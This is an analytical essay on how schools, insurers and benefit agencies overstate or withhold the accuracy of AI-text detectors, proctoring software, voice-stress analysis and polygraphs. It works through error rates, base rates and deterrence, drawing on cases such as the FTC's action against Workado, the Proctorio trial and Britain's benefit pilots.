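# Overstating how well AI catches cheating and fraud: what it deters and what it costs honest people

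## What detectors claim and how their errors are counted

Schools, insurers, benefit agencies and employers use software called detectors to look for cheating and fraud. A detector scores cases, such as essays, exam sessions, insurance claims or job applicants, and flags those that look suspicious. A finding is an institution's later decision that a person cheated. Many people who face a detector know it only through a sentence or two about how well it works. In October 2023, the Arizona company Workado, then called Content at Scale, advertised that its detector could "predict with 98.3% accuracy" whether a person or an AI had written a text. That claim might deter a student from handing in a chatbot's essay, but a student who was flagged despite writing every word would have to argue against the same number.

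Workado's accuracy figure had little to do with how its customers used the detector. In its August 2025 complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company had neither built the model nor tested it on the kind of text its customers submitted. Students in Norway had trained the model on research abstracts, half written by humans and half by ChatGPT, and had put their test results online. Workado used the students' result for academic text but sold the detector mainly for marketing copy. On non-academic text, the students' best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model identified only 53.2% of the AI-written samples.

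### The kinds of detector and the people who vouch for them

AI-text detectors like Workado's search a text for statistical patterns. According to the University of Kentucky's teaching centre, some compare the text's style with the known output of language models, while others learn to tell human and AI writing apart from large collections of both. Unlike plagiarism software, these detectors can't point to a page the student copied, so their scores are estimates.

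Exam-proctoring software monitors a candidate through the webcam and the screen and flags behaviour such as repeated glances away. Fraud-scoring systems compare a claim for insurance or benefits with records of earlier claims. Applicant-screening tools look for faked or AI-assisted answers in tests and interviews. Voice-analysis software rates each answer a claimant gives aloud to an insurer's questions. Clearspeed, which sells such a system, counts most of the ten largest British insurers among its customers. Its system outputs either "minimal risk" or "elevated risk", and in an interview with The Broker News the company said its signal "cannot be coached, profiled, or falsified". Claimants may refuse the test, but the insurer can then investigate them further for refusing, according to Manjit Rana of Insurance Times.

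Vendors, institutions and front-line staff do not always say the same thing about detectors. Turnitin, whose software many universities use to check student work, wrote in *Understanding false positives within our AI writing detection capabilities* that "if we say there's AI writing, we're very sure there is". Elsewhere it warns that a score should not be the sole basis for action against a student. The ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet* quotes that warning alongside a statement from the University at Buffalo, which requires instructors to have additional evidence. The same article quotes Keith Altman, a lawyer for accused students, who has seen professors "rely too heavily on these flawed tools". Altman has an interest in the matter, but the problem he describes is familiar. The Kentucky centre calls it automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output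 more authority than it deserves, and warns that it can affect even people who know the tool's limits. A vendor's caveat therefore helps an accused student only if the institution passes it on and the instructor follows it.

### Four numbers

Checking any of these claims requires four quantities. Sensitivity is the share of real cheating that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of honest cases that it flags. The base rate is the share of all cases that involve cheating. The share of flags that are wrong is the number of honest cases flagged divided by the total number of cases flagged. An accused person and anyone judging the accusation care most about this last number. Vendors cannot supply it because it depends on the base rate as well as the software.

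Suppose students hand in 1,000 essays, of which AI wrote 200. The detector has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%.

| | Flag | No flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Human-written | 8 | 792 | 800 |
| Total | 168 | 832 | 1,000 |

The detector flags 160 essays rightly and 8 wrongly, so about 4.8% of the flags are wrong. In general, with sensitivity s, false positive rate f and base rate b:

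share of flags that are wrong = f(1 − b) / [s·b + f(1 − b)]

In this formula, the share of flags that are wrong depends heavily on the base rate, the proportion of papers written by AI. Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026), in *Heads we win, tails you lose*, run a similar example with a sensitivity of 90% and the same 1% false positive rate. If AI wrote 300 of 1,000 papers, 2.5% of the flags are wrong. If it wrote 100, the share is 9.1%, and if it wrote only 10, the share is 52.4%. A flag from the same detector is therefore weaker evidence in a class where fewer students use AI, and a teacher rarely knows how many do.

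Bassett and colleagues argue that front-line staff commonly read a 1% false positive rate as meaning that a flag is 99% certain. This is the base rate fallacy. In *Understanding the false positive rate for sentences*, Annie Chechitelli, Turnitin's chief product officer, gives a false positive rate of around 4% for single sentences, then explains it as a "4% likelihood" concerning a sentence the software has highlighted. But a likelihood about highlighted sentences is the share of flags that are wrong, not the false positive rate. EdWeek Market Brief's *Turnitin Latest Company to Debut AI-Writing Detection Tool* reported that, at the product's launch, the company also said it flags a text only when "98 percent sure", in order to keep false positives under 1%. In a real classroom, the share of flags that are right depends on how many essays AI wrote. With the 80% sensitivity from the example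 above and a false positive rate of 1%, that share is 98% only if AI wrote about 38% of the essays.

Institutions also miscount detector errors, sometimes in ways that make the vendor look worse. When Washington State University dropped Turnitin's AI detector, its vice provost explained the decision to instructors in a memo, *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors* (Davis, 2026). Davis applied a 1% false positive rate to all 148,547 assessments that the university had run through the software in one term, and arrived at almost 1,485 wrong flags. But that rate applies only to work that students wrote themselves. If AI wrote a fifth of the assessments, the figure falls to about 1,190, which is still a lot of students, so the correction doesn't undermine Davis's point.

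Developers measure their detectors' error rates on texts of known origin, because outside a test nobody knows for certain who wrote a flagged essay. Turnitin confirmed its false positive rate of under 1% by running its software on 800,000 academic papers written before ChatGPT, according to Campus Technology's *Turnitin* (2023). This is a sensible way to count false positives, since every flag in such a collection is wrong. But it doesn't measure how often the detector catches AI-written text, and Bassett and colleagues doubt that students today still write as students did before chatbots.

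The vendor also chooses how suspicious a text must look before the software reports it. A higher threshold flags fewer honest writers but misses more AI-written work. Turnitin's rate of under 1% covers only documents in which the software finds at least 20% AI writing. Since July 2024 the company has shown an asterisk in place of any lower score, because wrong flags are more common at those scores, according to Mount Royal University's *Advisory* (2026). Other vendors now advertise much lower rates, such as Pangram's 0.02%. Penn (2026), in *AI Detectors and the Hidden Cost of False Accusations*, prefers to call this figure a false accusation rate. At that rate, six batches of 800 honest essays, the number in the example, would produce about one wrong flag. Independent tests have found rates from zero to 31%, depending on the tool.

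### Why one "accuracy" figure is not enough

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the detector classifies correctly. In the example it is (160 + 792) / 1,000, or 95.2%. (This figure and the 4.8% of flags that are wrong add up to 100 only by coincidence.) A second detector that caught all 200 AI-written essays and wrongly flagged 48 of the human ones would also be 95.2% accurate. But it would wrongly flag six times as many honest students, and about 19% of its flags would be wrong. A program that never flagged anything would be 80% accurate, because 800 of the 1,000 essays are human-written.

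The model behind Workado's product is a real example. In *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*, a summary of their own work, the students Sivesind and Winje report an accuracy of 98.2% on research abstracts, a sensitivity of 99.7%, and a precision of 96.8%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, so about 3% of the model's flags were wrong even on the kind of text it was built for. These figures are consistent with a test in which half the abstracts were AI-written, and they imply a false positive rate of about 3.3%. If AI wrote a tenth of the work in a class and both error rates stayed the same, about 23% of the model's flags would be wrong, a risk to honest students that the 98% accuracy figure doesn't show.

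The FTC itself misused the word "accuracy" when it announced the Workado settlement. It said that testing had shown an "accuracy rate" of 53% on general text, and an official compared the product to a coin toss. In the complaint, however, 53.2% is the sensitivity, and the accuracy is 74.5%. If half of the test samples were human-written and both figures come from the same test, the detector wrongly flagged only about 4% of the human texts, whereas a coin toss would have flagged half. The detector was poor at catching AI writing but much better at not flagging human writing, and "53% accurate" hides that difference as much as "98% accurate" did.

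### The believed chance of being caught

Economists usually describe the decision to cheat with a short rule. A person cheats if

gain > believed chance of being caught × penalty

Say a student values the time a chatbot would save at $200 and would pay $2,000 to avoid the penalty. The student cheats if they think the chance of being caught is below 10%.

The real chance of a finding against a student who cheats is roughly the share of essays the university checks, times the detector's sensitivity, times the share of flagged cheats against whom the university reaches a finding. If the university checks every essay, the detector catches 80% of the AI-written ones, and one in ten flagged cheats ends up with a finding, the chance is 8%. A student who knew this would cheat, unlike one who had read "98% accurate" and guessed that the chance was 50%.

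The deterrence rule includes only the believed chance of being caught. Raising the real chance costs money for better software, supervised exams and staff to investigate flags. Raising the believed chance may take only one sentence on a website, which makes overstating tempting. Years before the current products, British telephone insurers used voice equipment as a lie detector, and the insurer Highway credited it with cutting £11m of potential fraud. Insurance Times' *Telephone systems as good as ‘astrology’ academics claim* reports that two Swedish professors of linguistics and phonetics, Francisco Lacerda and Anders Eriksson, held that the equipment was no more reliable than flipping a coin. Under the deterrence rule, Highway and the professors could both be right, because claimants who believed in the equipment might have dropped dishonest claims whether or not it worked. However, the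 £11m is Highway's own figure, and the saving could have had other causes.

This simple version of the rule leaves out the chance that an honest person is punished too, and that chance changes the comparison between cheating and honesty.

### Overstating, withholding and disclosing

An institution that wants cheating to seem riskier can exaggerate how often it checks, how harshly it punishes, or how accurate its detector is. It can claim to check every essay when it checks one in twenty, or threaten expulsion when it normally gives a warning. These claims are deceptive and may frighten honest students too, but they don't make a particular flag look like better evidence. An exaggerated accuracy claim does. An instructor who hears that the software is 98% accurate believes he has learned whether the flag is right, and the accused student must then persuade him otherwise.

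The rule also directly uses only one part of an accuracy claim, the software's sensitivity, because a would-be cheat wants to know whether it will catch AI writing. The false positive rate does not appear in the rule directly, though a low one may make staff more willing to turn a flag into a finding. An institution could in principle exaggerate how much cheating it catches and still be frank about how often it flags honest people, but a single exaggerated accuracy figure makes the software look better than it is on both.

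Overstating, then, means leading people to believe that a detector is more reliable than the speaker has evidence for. A claim that later proves correct was still an overstatement if the speaker lacked that evidence when making it. The FTC's settlement with Workado sets a similar standard. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) explains that the company may make claims about a detector's efficacy only if they are not misleading and rest on "competent and reliable evidence", and that it must post a description of that evidence on its website. The order, which the FTC later made final, binds only Workado and does not cover what a university may tell its students, but the standard is easy to apply elsewhere.

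Withholding means admitting that detection exists while refusing to say how well or how often it works, as in "We run some essays through detection software and do not publish details." Disclosing means publishing the error rates, the limits and what a flag leads to. In Washington State's memo, Davis does part of this by giving an estimated error rate and telling instructors that a detector's output cannot be the sole support for a case. One speaker can do several of these things. Turnitin publishes a false positive rate and explains why it hides low scores, but also says that it is "very sure".

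Overstating is hardest to distinguish from withholding when every word is true. Suppose a university tells its students, "We use advanced AI detection." It does run a detector, but its own trials show that the software catches half of AI-written essays, and most students conclude from the announcement that it catches nearly all of them. Although the announcement is literally true, the university has overstated what its detector can do, because it has led students to believe something its own evidence contradicts. In the Workado case, the FTC likewise counted claims made "expressly or by implication".

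A university cannot answer for every idea about AI that students bring to the announcement. If students already think that detectors are infallible, and the university says only that it uses one and will not discuss its performance, it withholds a correction but does not add to the error. Calling the detector "advanced" does add to it, because the word serves only to suggest that the software works well. But if the university's trials had shown a sensitivity of 95% and hardly any wrong flags, the same sentence would only withhold information, since what students guessed would be close to the truth. Whether the sentence misleads therefore depends on what an ordinary student would take it to mean and what evidence the university could produce to support it. A university that has run no trials and has seen only the vendor's brochure could produce very little, which was roughly Workado's position.

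## The case for claiming more than a detector can do

Few institutions would defend overstating under that name, but many share its purpose. When Highway, then Britain's eighth-largest motor insurer, decided to run claimants' phone calls through a voice-analysis machine, it wanted to discourage fraudulent claims as well as catch them, according to The Irish Times' *Insurer to use lie-detection test*. The full argument for exaggerating in pursuit of that aim needs five premises:

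1. People decide whether to cheat by the chance of being caught that they believe in, whatever the real chance is.
2. A confident claim about a detector raises the believed chance.
3. Staff check every flag before the institution punishes anyone.
4. Honest people gain when others cheat less, because premiums fall and grades mean something.
5. Would-be cheats do not find out that the claim was exaggerated.

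### Why someone might accept the argument

In the earlier example, a $2,000 penalty and an 8% real chance of a finding deter only students who would gain less than $160 from cheating. If the university persuades students that the chance is 50%, it deters anyone who would gain less than $1,000. To do this honestly, it would have to raise the real chance to 50%, which means far more surveillance, or make the penalty about six times as harsh. So a person who dislikes both surveillance and heavy punishment has a reason to like the bluff, and the students it deters never face a hearing.

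A confident claim can move beliefs this far because students and claimants have little else to go on. They can't test the detector without risking the penalty, and "98% accurate" sounds like a measurement. The claim doesn't have to convince them completely. To be deterred, a student who would gain $200 by cheating only has to raise their estimate of the chance of being caught from 5% to 15%.

The bluff seems to do honest people no harm because insurers promise to check flags. Highway promised that it would not refuse a claim solely because of the machine's result. Another insurer, esure, went further and said it would "never" treat voice analysis as evidence of potential fraud, according to Out-Law's *Insurance claims line detects stress to fight fraud*. It would use the analysis only to direct investigators towards hard evidence. On this view, the exaggeration deters cheats before they make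 a claim, and ordinary evidence decides the claims that people do make.

If the bluff works, staff also have fewer flags to check. In the earlier example, the detector flagged 168 of 1,000 essays when AI had written 200 of them. If an announcement cuts the 200 to 50, the same detector flags about 50 essays, and staff can spend more than three times as long on each. They would need the time, because the share of flags that are wrong rises from 4.8% to about 19% as cheating becomes rarer. Each flag is therefore weaker evidence, even though the announcement presents it as strong.

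Insurers argue that reducing fraud helps honest customers. Gordon Hannah, esure's head of claims, said that "the honest majority is fed up with funding the cost of fraud". According to Pinsent Masons' *HBOS uses lie detector to spot crooked calls*, a spokesman for the bank HBOS, which tried voice analysis on its insurance customers, said that less fraud would mean lower premiums and that "genuine claimants have nothing to fear". In education, the comparable benefit is protecting the value of a degree. Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues write in *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* that a diploma becomes essentially worthless if a university cannot test its students reliably.

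The exaggeration may also be hard to expose. A cheat who gets away with it can't tell whether the detector is weak or he was lucky, and honest people never test it. Most people make an insurance claim only every few years, and the institution decides who sees the results of its own trials.

Each step of the argument can be checked against different evidence. Tax authorities have sent taxpayers letters stating different chances of an audit, and researchers have warned students and job applicants about detectors. Both kinds of experiment can show whether a claim about detection changes what people do. Wrongful-accusation cases and experiments on false confessions show how good the checking is in practice. Error-rate studies show how many honest people are harmed by the deterrence that benefits the rest, and what happens after a bluff is exposed shows how long people keep believing the claim.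 Institutions have also tried something close to this policy, more or less knowingly, with proctoring software, voice analysis and the polygraph.

### A proctoring system that flagged nobody

During the pandemic, the University of Twente in the Netherlands was deciding whether to use Proctorio, an exam-proctoring program that gives each exam session a suspicion level from 0 to 100. Staff can then watch the recording. Bergmans and colleagues at the university ran a controlled trial to measure how often the program caught cheats and how often it flagged honest students.

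The university paid 30 volunteers, all computer science undergraduates, to take a mock exam on a first-year course they had already completed. The researchers asked six of them to cheat in any way they could devise, and another five to take the test honestly but act nervously, to see whether nervous behaviour would produce false flags. The other 19 behaved as they would in a real exam. Six members of staff then reviewed the recordings, with one reviewer per recording. They didn't know which role each student had, but they could see what the software had marked.

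Proctorio flagged none of the six cheats and none of the 24 honest students, including the nervous ones. The human reviewers caught one cheat, and one reviewer wrongly suspected an honest student. The software's false positive rate of zero is less impressive given that, under the default settings, no student reached 60, the level Proctorio counts as highly suspicious.

Even if the scores were all low, ranking students by them might have been useful. Eindhoven University of Technology advises staff always to review the fifth of students with the highest suspicion levels. Under the default settings, only one of the six cheats was in that group, about as many as a random draw would include. The researchers, who knew who had cheated, then adjusted the settings for each cheat in turn, but still could not move three of the six into the top fifth.

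Bergmans and colleagues conclude that Proctorio's sensitivity is very close to zero, but six cheats are too few to be sure of that. Software that caught a third of such students would still miss all six about 9% of the time. The cheats were also more skilled than most students and could plan together. The evidence on honest students is weaker still, since a detector with a 5% false positive rate would flag none of 24 honest people about 29% of the time. But the trial does rule out a sensitivity close to what a student would infer from a confident announcement.

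Yet in a survey of all 30 students, a clear majority said that using Proctorio would prevent cheating. The researchers therefore compare online proctoring to a placebo, which does some good because people believe that it works or might work. They advise policymakers to weigh the software's cost, which can be considerable, against the "marginal benefits" of this effect.

In their explanation, the researchers distinguish crude cheating from skilled cheating. Any camera would deter the crude kind, such as friends sitting side by side and openly working together, so a much simpler system than Proctorio would do. Against more skilled cheating, the software can deter only students who think it might catch them. The researchers doubt that this is enough, since some students trust their own technical ability and others enjoy the challenge of beating a system. They suggest using a human invigilator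 who watches a small group live and records nothing, which they expect would deter cheating just as well.

The placebo comparison only partly supports overstating, because the survey measured what students predicted and nobody in the trial had anything to gain by cheating. Bergmans and colleagues also cite a study of behaviour in real courses, by Dendir and Maxwell, in which average scores in two online courses fell by 10 to 20% after the university introduced webcam proctoring. That is what one would expect if students had been cheating and then stopped. Another team found a gap of only about 3% and attributed it to the anxiety of being watched. Neither result shows that a false claim about accuracy deters more cheating than a camera alone.

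### The bogus pipeline

Psychologists have tested more directly what people do when they believe in a machine that doesn't work. In *The Bogus Pipeline*, Jones and Sigall (1971) wanted to measure attitudes that people are reluctant to admit. They connected participants to a device, persuaded them that it could read the direction and strength of their feelings, and asked them to predict its readings. They reasoned that people would report their real attitudes to avoid being shown wrong by the machine. The device couldn't read feelings, but in all four experiments the researchers found they could convince people that it did.

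Others used the method for the next two decades. *Twenty years of bogus pipeline research* (Roese and Jamieson, 1993) combined 31 studies and found that people connected to the fake machine gave answers that were, on average, less skewed towards what sounds respectable. The effect was larger when participants had to guess the machine's reading, as in the original design. After some experiments, participants refused to believe researchers who told them the machine was fake. These findings support the premise that belief matters more than real accuracy, and suggest that a bluff might last.

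These experiments are only weak evidence of what a claim on a university's website would do, though. The researchers usually backed up their claim that the machine was accurate with a staged demonstration, for example by secretly obtaining a participant's answers to some questions and making the dial reproduce them. Participants also risked little by admitting to an opinion in a laboratory, whereas a claimant who admits to fraud loses the money and may face prosecution. And they chose their answers with the machine in front of them, while a student is alone at home when deciding whether to use a chatbot, perhaps weeks after reading the policy.

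A study in an Oklahoma jail, described in Damphousse's *Voice Stress Analysis*, came closer to real stakes. Researchers asked more than 300 arrestees about recent drug use while two voice-analysis programs assessed their answers, then compared the answers with urine tests. The programs identified only 15% of those who lied. But the arrestees lied much less often than those in an earlier project that had asked the same questions without voice analysis. *Assessing the Validity of Voice Stress Analysis Tools in a Jail Setting*, the study's full report, attributes this to the bogus pipeline effect. If that is right, a detector that missed most lies still prevented many. However, the researchers did not randomly assign arrestees to face the software or not, so other differences between the two groups may explain part of the gap.

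### Lie detectors for motor insurance

One of the two programs in the jail, Layered Voice Analysis, came from the Israeli company Nemesysco, whose software was also used in the British benefit trials. British insurers had started using voice analysis in the early 2000s, mostly through a supplier called Digilog. The software first measures a caller's normal voice during easy questions, such as name and address, then checks for signs of stress while a claims handler asks about the claim.

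Digilog's best-known result came from motor theft claims at Highway. Insurance Times' *Trials show lie detectors can halve motor theft claim costs, says Digilog* reported the company's claim that its software had cut Highway's use of loss adjusters, who are outside claims investigators, by about half. That figure measures how much investigating Highway paid for. Correctly recognising honest claims would save Highway money and annoy fewer customers, but letting dishonest claims through without investigation would save the same money.

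Direct Line, a larger insurer, made the comparison needed to distinguish these. During a 12-month pilot on motor theft claims, it compared the software's results with its own investigators' findings. It dropped the software because the two did not agree closely enough, and told The Independent that the software "simply did not work" (*Insurance firm admits lie detectors just don't work*).

Most of the other success stories rest on withdrawn claims. Rossi reports in *The truth will out* that about a quarter of Admiral's policyholders who reported a stolen vehicle withdrew the claim after the insurer introduced the software. Insurance Times put the figure at around 20%. If the software picked up irregular stress, the claims handler rang back, offered the policyholder a chance to withdraw, and even suggested checking again whether the car was really gone.

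Insurers and journalists readily reported such withdrawals as fraud. Rossi reports that the proportion of motor claims withdrawn at Highway rose from 5% to 18%. In Insurance & Technology, a Highway manager gave almost the same two figures for the share of theft claims that the company identified as fraudulent. Insurance Times' *Highway extends lie detector use* says that Highway queried 18% of claims and that about 60% of those claimants withdrew, which would be only about 11% of all claims. HBOS also combined different outcomes in one figure. According to Finextra's *Halifax General Insurance begins roll out of lie detection software*, HBOS selected 30% of claims in its trial for further investigation, and of these 40% "were subsequently withdrawn by the claimant, rejected or investigated further". That 40% could include claims that HBOS investigated and then paid in full.

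There are two reasons not to count withdrawn claims as deterred fraud. First, deterrence happens before a claim. People who withdraw have already phoned in, so the announcement did not deter them from trying. To measure deterrence, an insurer would have to look at how many claims were never made. Second, honest people also withdraw, because the car may turn up or the loss may be too small to be worth a second round of questioning. Some will drop a valid claim because they can't bear the suspicion.

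Even a modest tendency for honest claimants to withdraw when questioned matters, because most claimants are honest. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 claims are dishonest, and that questioning makes 60% of the dishonest claimants and 10% of the honest ones withdraw. The insurer records 150 withdrawals, 90 of them from honest people. It saves money on all 150, so it has no financial reason to find out which claims were honest.

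It also isn't clear that the software caused the withdrawals. The insurer AXA tried a rival method, in which trained interviewers questioned claimants without voice software, and the share of claims that went unpaid rose from 4.2% to 45%. Cook concluded in *VFM results show that old-fashioned claims handlers have the upper hand* that fraud might be ten times more common than insurers had thought. That follows only if almost everyone who went unpaid was lying. Katie Puckett, another journalist who compared the two methods, suspected that the questioning accounted for most of the effect in both. In one of her examples, the claims director at Provident Insurance counted it as a success when people the software rated high-risk abandoned their claims or never called back. If tough questions are enough to make cheats withdraw, an insurer gains little by exaggerating what its software can do.

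### The benefit trials

In 2007 the London borough of Harrow began testing voice analysis on people claiming help with rent and local tax. TechRadar's *Voice recognition scheme traps benefit scammers* reported that the software rated 119 claimants, 12% of those assessed, as high-risk, and that investigators found 43 of them were receiving incorrect payments. Investigators did not find this for the other 76, or 64% of those flagged. The 43 were not necessarily committing fraud, since honest mistakes also cause incorrect payments. Without a count of incorrect payments among the roughly 870 claimants the software passed, nobody can say whether flagged claimants were more likely to be receiving them than claimants chosen at random.

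More than a quarter of existing claimants in Harrow admitted that their circumstances had changed and they no longer needed benefits, twice the normal rate. Griselda Colvin, Harrow's head of benefits, credited "the technology and the threat of the system". This is the best evidence from voice analysis that the bluff works. But Harrow was also phoning people and asking them detailed questions, which may have been enough to make them report a pay rise.

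The Department for Work and Pensions, Britain's welfare ministry, then funded trials across the country and commissioned interviews with participating staff and claimants in four areas, reported in *Voice Risk Analysis Pilots* (Adams, Oldfield and colleagues, 2010). Every caller heard a scripted message that the council would analyse the call using "techniques and technology" to prevent fraud. Hardly any of the claimants interviewed had understood that their voice would be analysed, and staff thought that most callers paid no attention to the message. A threat that people don't notice cannot deter them, so these trials tested the software much more than the bluff's power to deter.

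Staff had little faith in the software, which alerted them with a beep in the earpiece. They told the researchers that wind, a television or a cough could set it off. They thought speaking to claimants by phone did the most to bring out the truth, followed by the detailed script, their own ear for evasive answers and, last, the beeps.

The same study shows how a promise to check every flag can fail even when everyone keeps it. In Barking and Dagenham, a claimant whom staff rated high-risk had 24 hours to call back for a second interview. Those who did not call got a letter offering another chance before the council cancelled the claim. A Coventry staff member, whose council gave claimants five days, said that the people they were most concerned about often didn't call back, "so they're not getting into the system". Nobody established whether these people were dishonest. Adams and colleagues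 could not include the claimants whose experience matters most to the argument, because they found too few who had dropped out and too few honest ones whom the process had rated high-risk.

The people they did reach were all rated low-risk, but their accounts give some idea of what could go wrong. One man with depression and anxiety, whose claim was genuine, said he had felt nervous throughout the call. Others thought that if they had known about the software, their nerves would have made them look dishonest. Overstating what a stress detector can do may therefore raise its false positive rate, because a frightening claim puts more stress into honest people's voices.

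An insurance broker who stammers described this danger in a 2006 article, which the British charity STAMMA republished as *Worries over Voice Risk Analysis to combat crime*. The broker explained that the software typically scored hesitation against the caller, and that two bad scores were usually enough to make a claim high-risk. The insurer might then check the person's credit record and send an investigator who already suspected them, while a fluent claimant went straight through. The broker worried that just knowing this would make calls harder for people who stammer. When esure said that false positives would "never occur", it meant that no genuine claim would be turned down. It could have kept that promise and still treated honest customers who stammer as suspects and investigated them.

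The ministry dropped voice risk analysis (VRA) in 2010. The Irish Times' *UK drops lie detector plans for welfare cheats* reports that it had spent £2.16 million and drawn on 45,000 calls, and that only five of 23 local pilots counted as a success. In its reply to *Freedom of Information request 3039/2011* (2011), the Department for Work and Pensions said that it "could not conclude that VRA worked effectively and consistently in a benefits environment".

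This public verdict did not stop others from using the technology. Cornwall's council hired the outsourcing firm Capita to run voice analysis on people claiming a tax discount for living alone. *UK politician slams 'lie detector' fraud tests* (Lawless, 2013) reported that Fiona Ferguson, the leader of the council's Conservative group, resigned from the cabinet because of the effect on "the vast majority of honest claimants". Ministry of Truth's blog post *Capita still peddling pseudoscience to local authorities* quotes and attacks a news story in which Southwark's council, in London, credited its system with catching nearly 4,000 people. In 2019 STAMMA noted that some insurers still used voice analysis. At least some institutions that bought the software still accepted the claim after it had been refuted, though claimants may not have.

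### What the polygraph did to the people who ran it

The most careful official treatment of this kind of bluff concerns an older machine, the polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. After a spying scare at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, the US Department of Energy asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, whether polygraph tests could screen the department's employees. The Council answered in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003).

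The council accepted much of the argument for overstating. It judged that polygraph screening probably had some value in deterring security violations and prompting admissions, and that this value came from people's beliefs about the test, not from its accuracy. It wrote that a belief that the polygraph is highly accurate "probably enhances" its deterrent effect. It found no evidence that a real polygraph produces more confessions than an inert machine that people believe is real. But it based its view of deterrence on field reports and indirect evidence, since no study had measured the effect directly.

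The polygraph did badly as a detector. The council imagined testing 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, with a polygraph more accurate than the research gave it reason to expect. Examiners could set the test either strictly enough to catch most of the spies or leniently enough that few loyal employees failed.

| | Strict setting | Lenient setting |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
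| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Share of failures that are wrong | 99.5% | 95.1% |

On the strict setting, investigators would have to look into 1,606 people to find eight spies. On the lenient setting, the test classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, and an agency could truthfully advertise that figure even though eight of the ten spies would keep their jobs. The council advised against relying on the polygraph to screen employees, and said that agencies that used it anyway should treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further.

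The council worried most about officials. Misplaced faith in the polygraph might help deter the people who take it, but officials who shared that faith might relax other precautions because everyone had passed. They might also spend money on polygraphs when it would do more good elsewhere, and lose skilled staff who wrongly failed the test or left for fear of failing it. *The Limits of the Polygraph*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology by members of the committee behind the study, reports that many officials in intelligence and law enforcement believed, contrary to the evidence, that the existing tests would find most spies.

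A defender of overstating could answer that an agency should tell its officials the truth and exaggerate only to everyone else. In security work that is nearly impossible because, as the council pointed out, the officials take the test too. A university could try it by making one claim on its website and another in its staff manual. But to check flags properly, every instructor who handles one and every member of a disciplinary panel would have to know the real error rates, and the bluff would fail if any of them told a student the truth.

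## The case for saying nothing about how well detection works

An agency that withholds its detection figures, unlike one that bluffs about them, doesn't have to tell its staff one thing and the public another. It can give everyone on a disciplinary panel the detector's real error rates, ask them to keep the numbers confidential, and truthfully tell the public only that it checks some cases and won't say how many or how well. If a panel member leaks the numbers, the agency loses a secret but isn't caught lying.

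It is less obvious why silence should deter anyone, since people who know nothing about a detector might underestimate it as easily as overestimate it. The most developed answer comes from the economics of insurance. In *The fog of fraud*, Lang and Wambach (2013) argue that some people dislike unknown odds more than known ones (ambiguity aversion), and that an insurer loses the deterrent effect of this dislike when it publishes the odds of being caught.

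### Why an insurer might keep its audit rate secret

Earlier economists had advised insurers to announce what share of claims they would audit. A high rate would deter false claims, but the insurer would then have little fraud left to find. Because audits cost money, it would be tempted to skip them, and policyholders who foresaw this would ignore the announcement. The economists suggested making the announcement binding, for example by handing the audits to someone else. Yet insurers rarely publish their audit rates or try to make such promises believable, and Lang and Wambach wanted to explain why.

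Suppose a false claim gains $1,000 if it succeeds and costs $4,000 if the insurer catches it. If the chance of being caught is p, the average gain from lying is

1,000(1 − p) − 4,000p

This is zero when p is 20%. If the true chance is 15%, a claimant who knows this expects to gain $250 by lying, and lies. Another claimant knows only that the chance is somewhere between 5% and 40%, and judges the lie by the worse end of that range. At 40%, a false claim loses $1,000 on average, so this person stays honest. If the insurer published the 15% figure, the second claimant would no longer fear a 40% chance and would lie too.

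Such a range might also deter simply because people guess too high. Its midpoint is 22.5%, so a claimant who thought every rate in it equally likely would overestimate the real rate and stay honest. *Contracting in the Presence of Uncertainty* (Lang, 2012), which contains a full version of the model, rules this out by assuming that claimants' guesses are right on average. For instance, a claimant might give five chances in seven to a rate of 5% and two in seven to a rate of 40%, which averages 15%. Someone who cares only about the average would still lie, but someone averse to ambiguity gives the 40% extra weight and may stay honest. The insurer then benefits from claimants' doubt without needing them to be mistaken, which makes silence easier to defend than a bluff.

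A little doubt about the detection rate can be enough to deter a claimant. In a preliminary version of *The fog of fraud*, Lang and Wambach (2008) measure this doubt with a number A between 0 and 1. If the true rate is p, the claimant considers every rate from (1 − A)p to (1 − A)p + A and acts on the highest. When p is 15%, an A of 0.06 raises the top of the range to just over 20%. If A is 0.1, the insurer can deter this claimant by catching about 11% of false claims, whereas a published rate would have to be 20%.

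An announcement can deter more fraud than silence. In the model, an insurer that bound itself to audit 20% of claims would end fraud completely, whereas silent insurers always leave some. But silence can save money. Some insurers audit cheaply and others at great expense, and policyholders can't tell which kind they have.

Take 1,000 policyholders, of whom 100 have a genuine loss of $1,000. Suppose that 15% of insurers can audit a claim for $100 while the rest pay $500, and that an insurer keeps $2,000 of the penalty from each cheat it catches. Fear of meeting a cheap auditor keeps all but nine of the other 900 policyholders honest. The insurer then receives 109 claims, nine of them false, and an audit brings in about $248 on average in penalties and refused payments. The cheap auditor therefore checks every claim and the expensive one checks none. On top of genuine claims, fraud and auditing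 cost them:

| Cost of one audit | Binding promise to audit 20% | Silence |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $2,000 | a gain of $7,100 |
| $500 | $10,000 | $9,000 |

Both do better by saying nothing. The expensive auditor benefits because people fear more auditing than it actually does. The cheap one makes money from the nine people it catches, so it would lose money by deterring them. The result is fragile, because the expensive auditor would do better to publish if more than ten people lied. Silence therefore has to deter nearly everyone who would still lie if told the chance was 15%. Lang finds that insurers generally prefer to publish when their audit costs are similar.

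In the model, a rival insurer can't win customers by publishing its audit rate. Insurers set premiums before they learn what audits will cost them, so they base premiums on the average cost, which in this example is $8.80 per policyholder if the insurer makes a binding promise and about $6.60 if it stays silent. A rival that promised to publish would have to charge about $2 more for the same cover.

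Lang offers only a little evidence that institutions gain this way. An insurance executive told the economists that publishing detailed data on fraud detection might encourage more policyholders to try fraud, and the US tax authority has called "the uncertainty in the minds of the taxpayers" one of its tools. Both have their own reasons to like secrecy. A stronger test would compare how people behave when they know the odds of being caught and when they don't. A Bulgarian letter that didn't state the chance of a tax audit comes closer to that.

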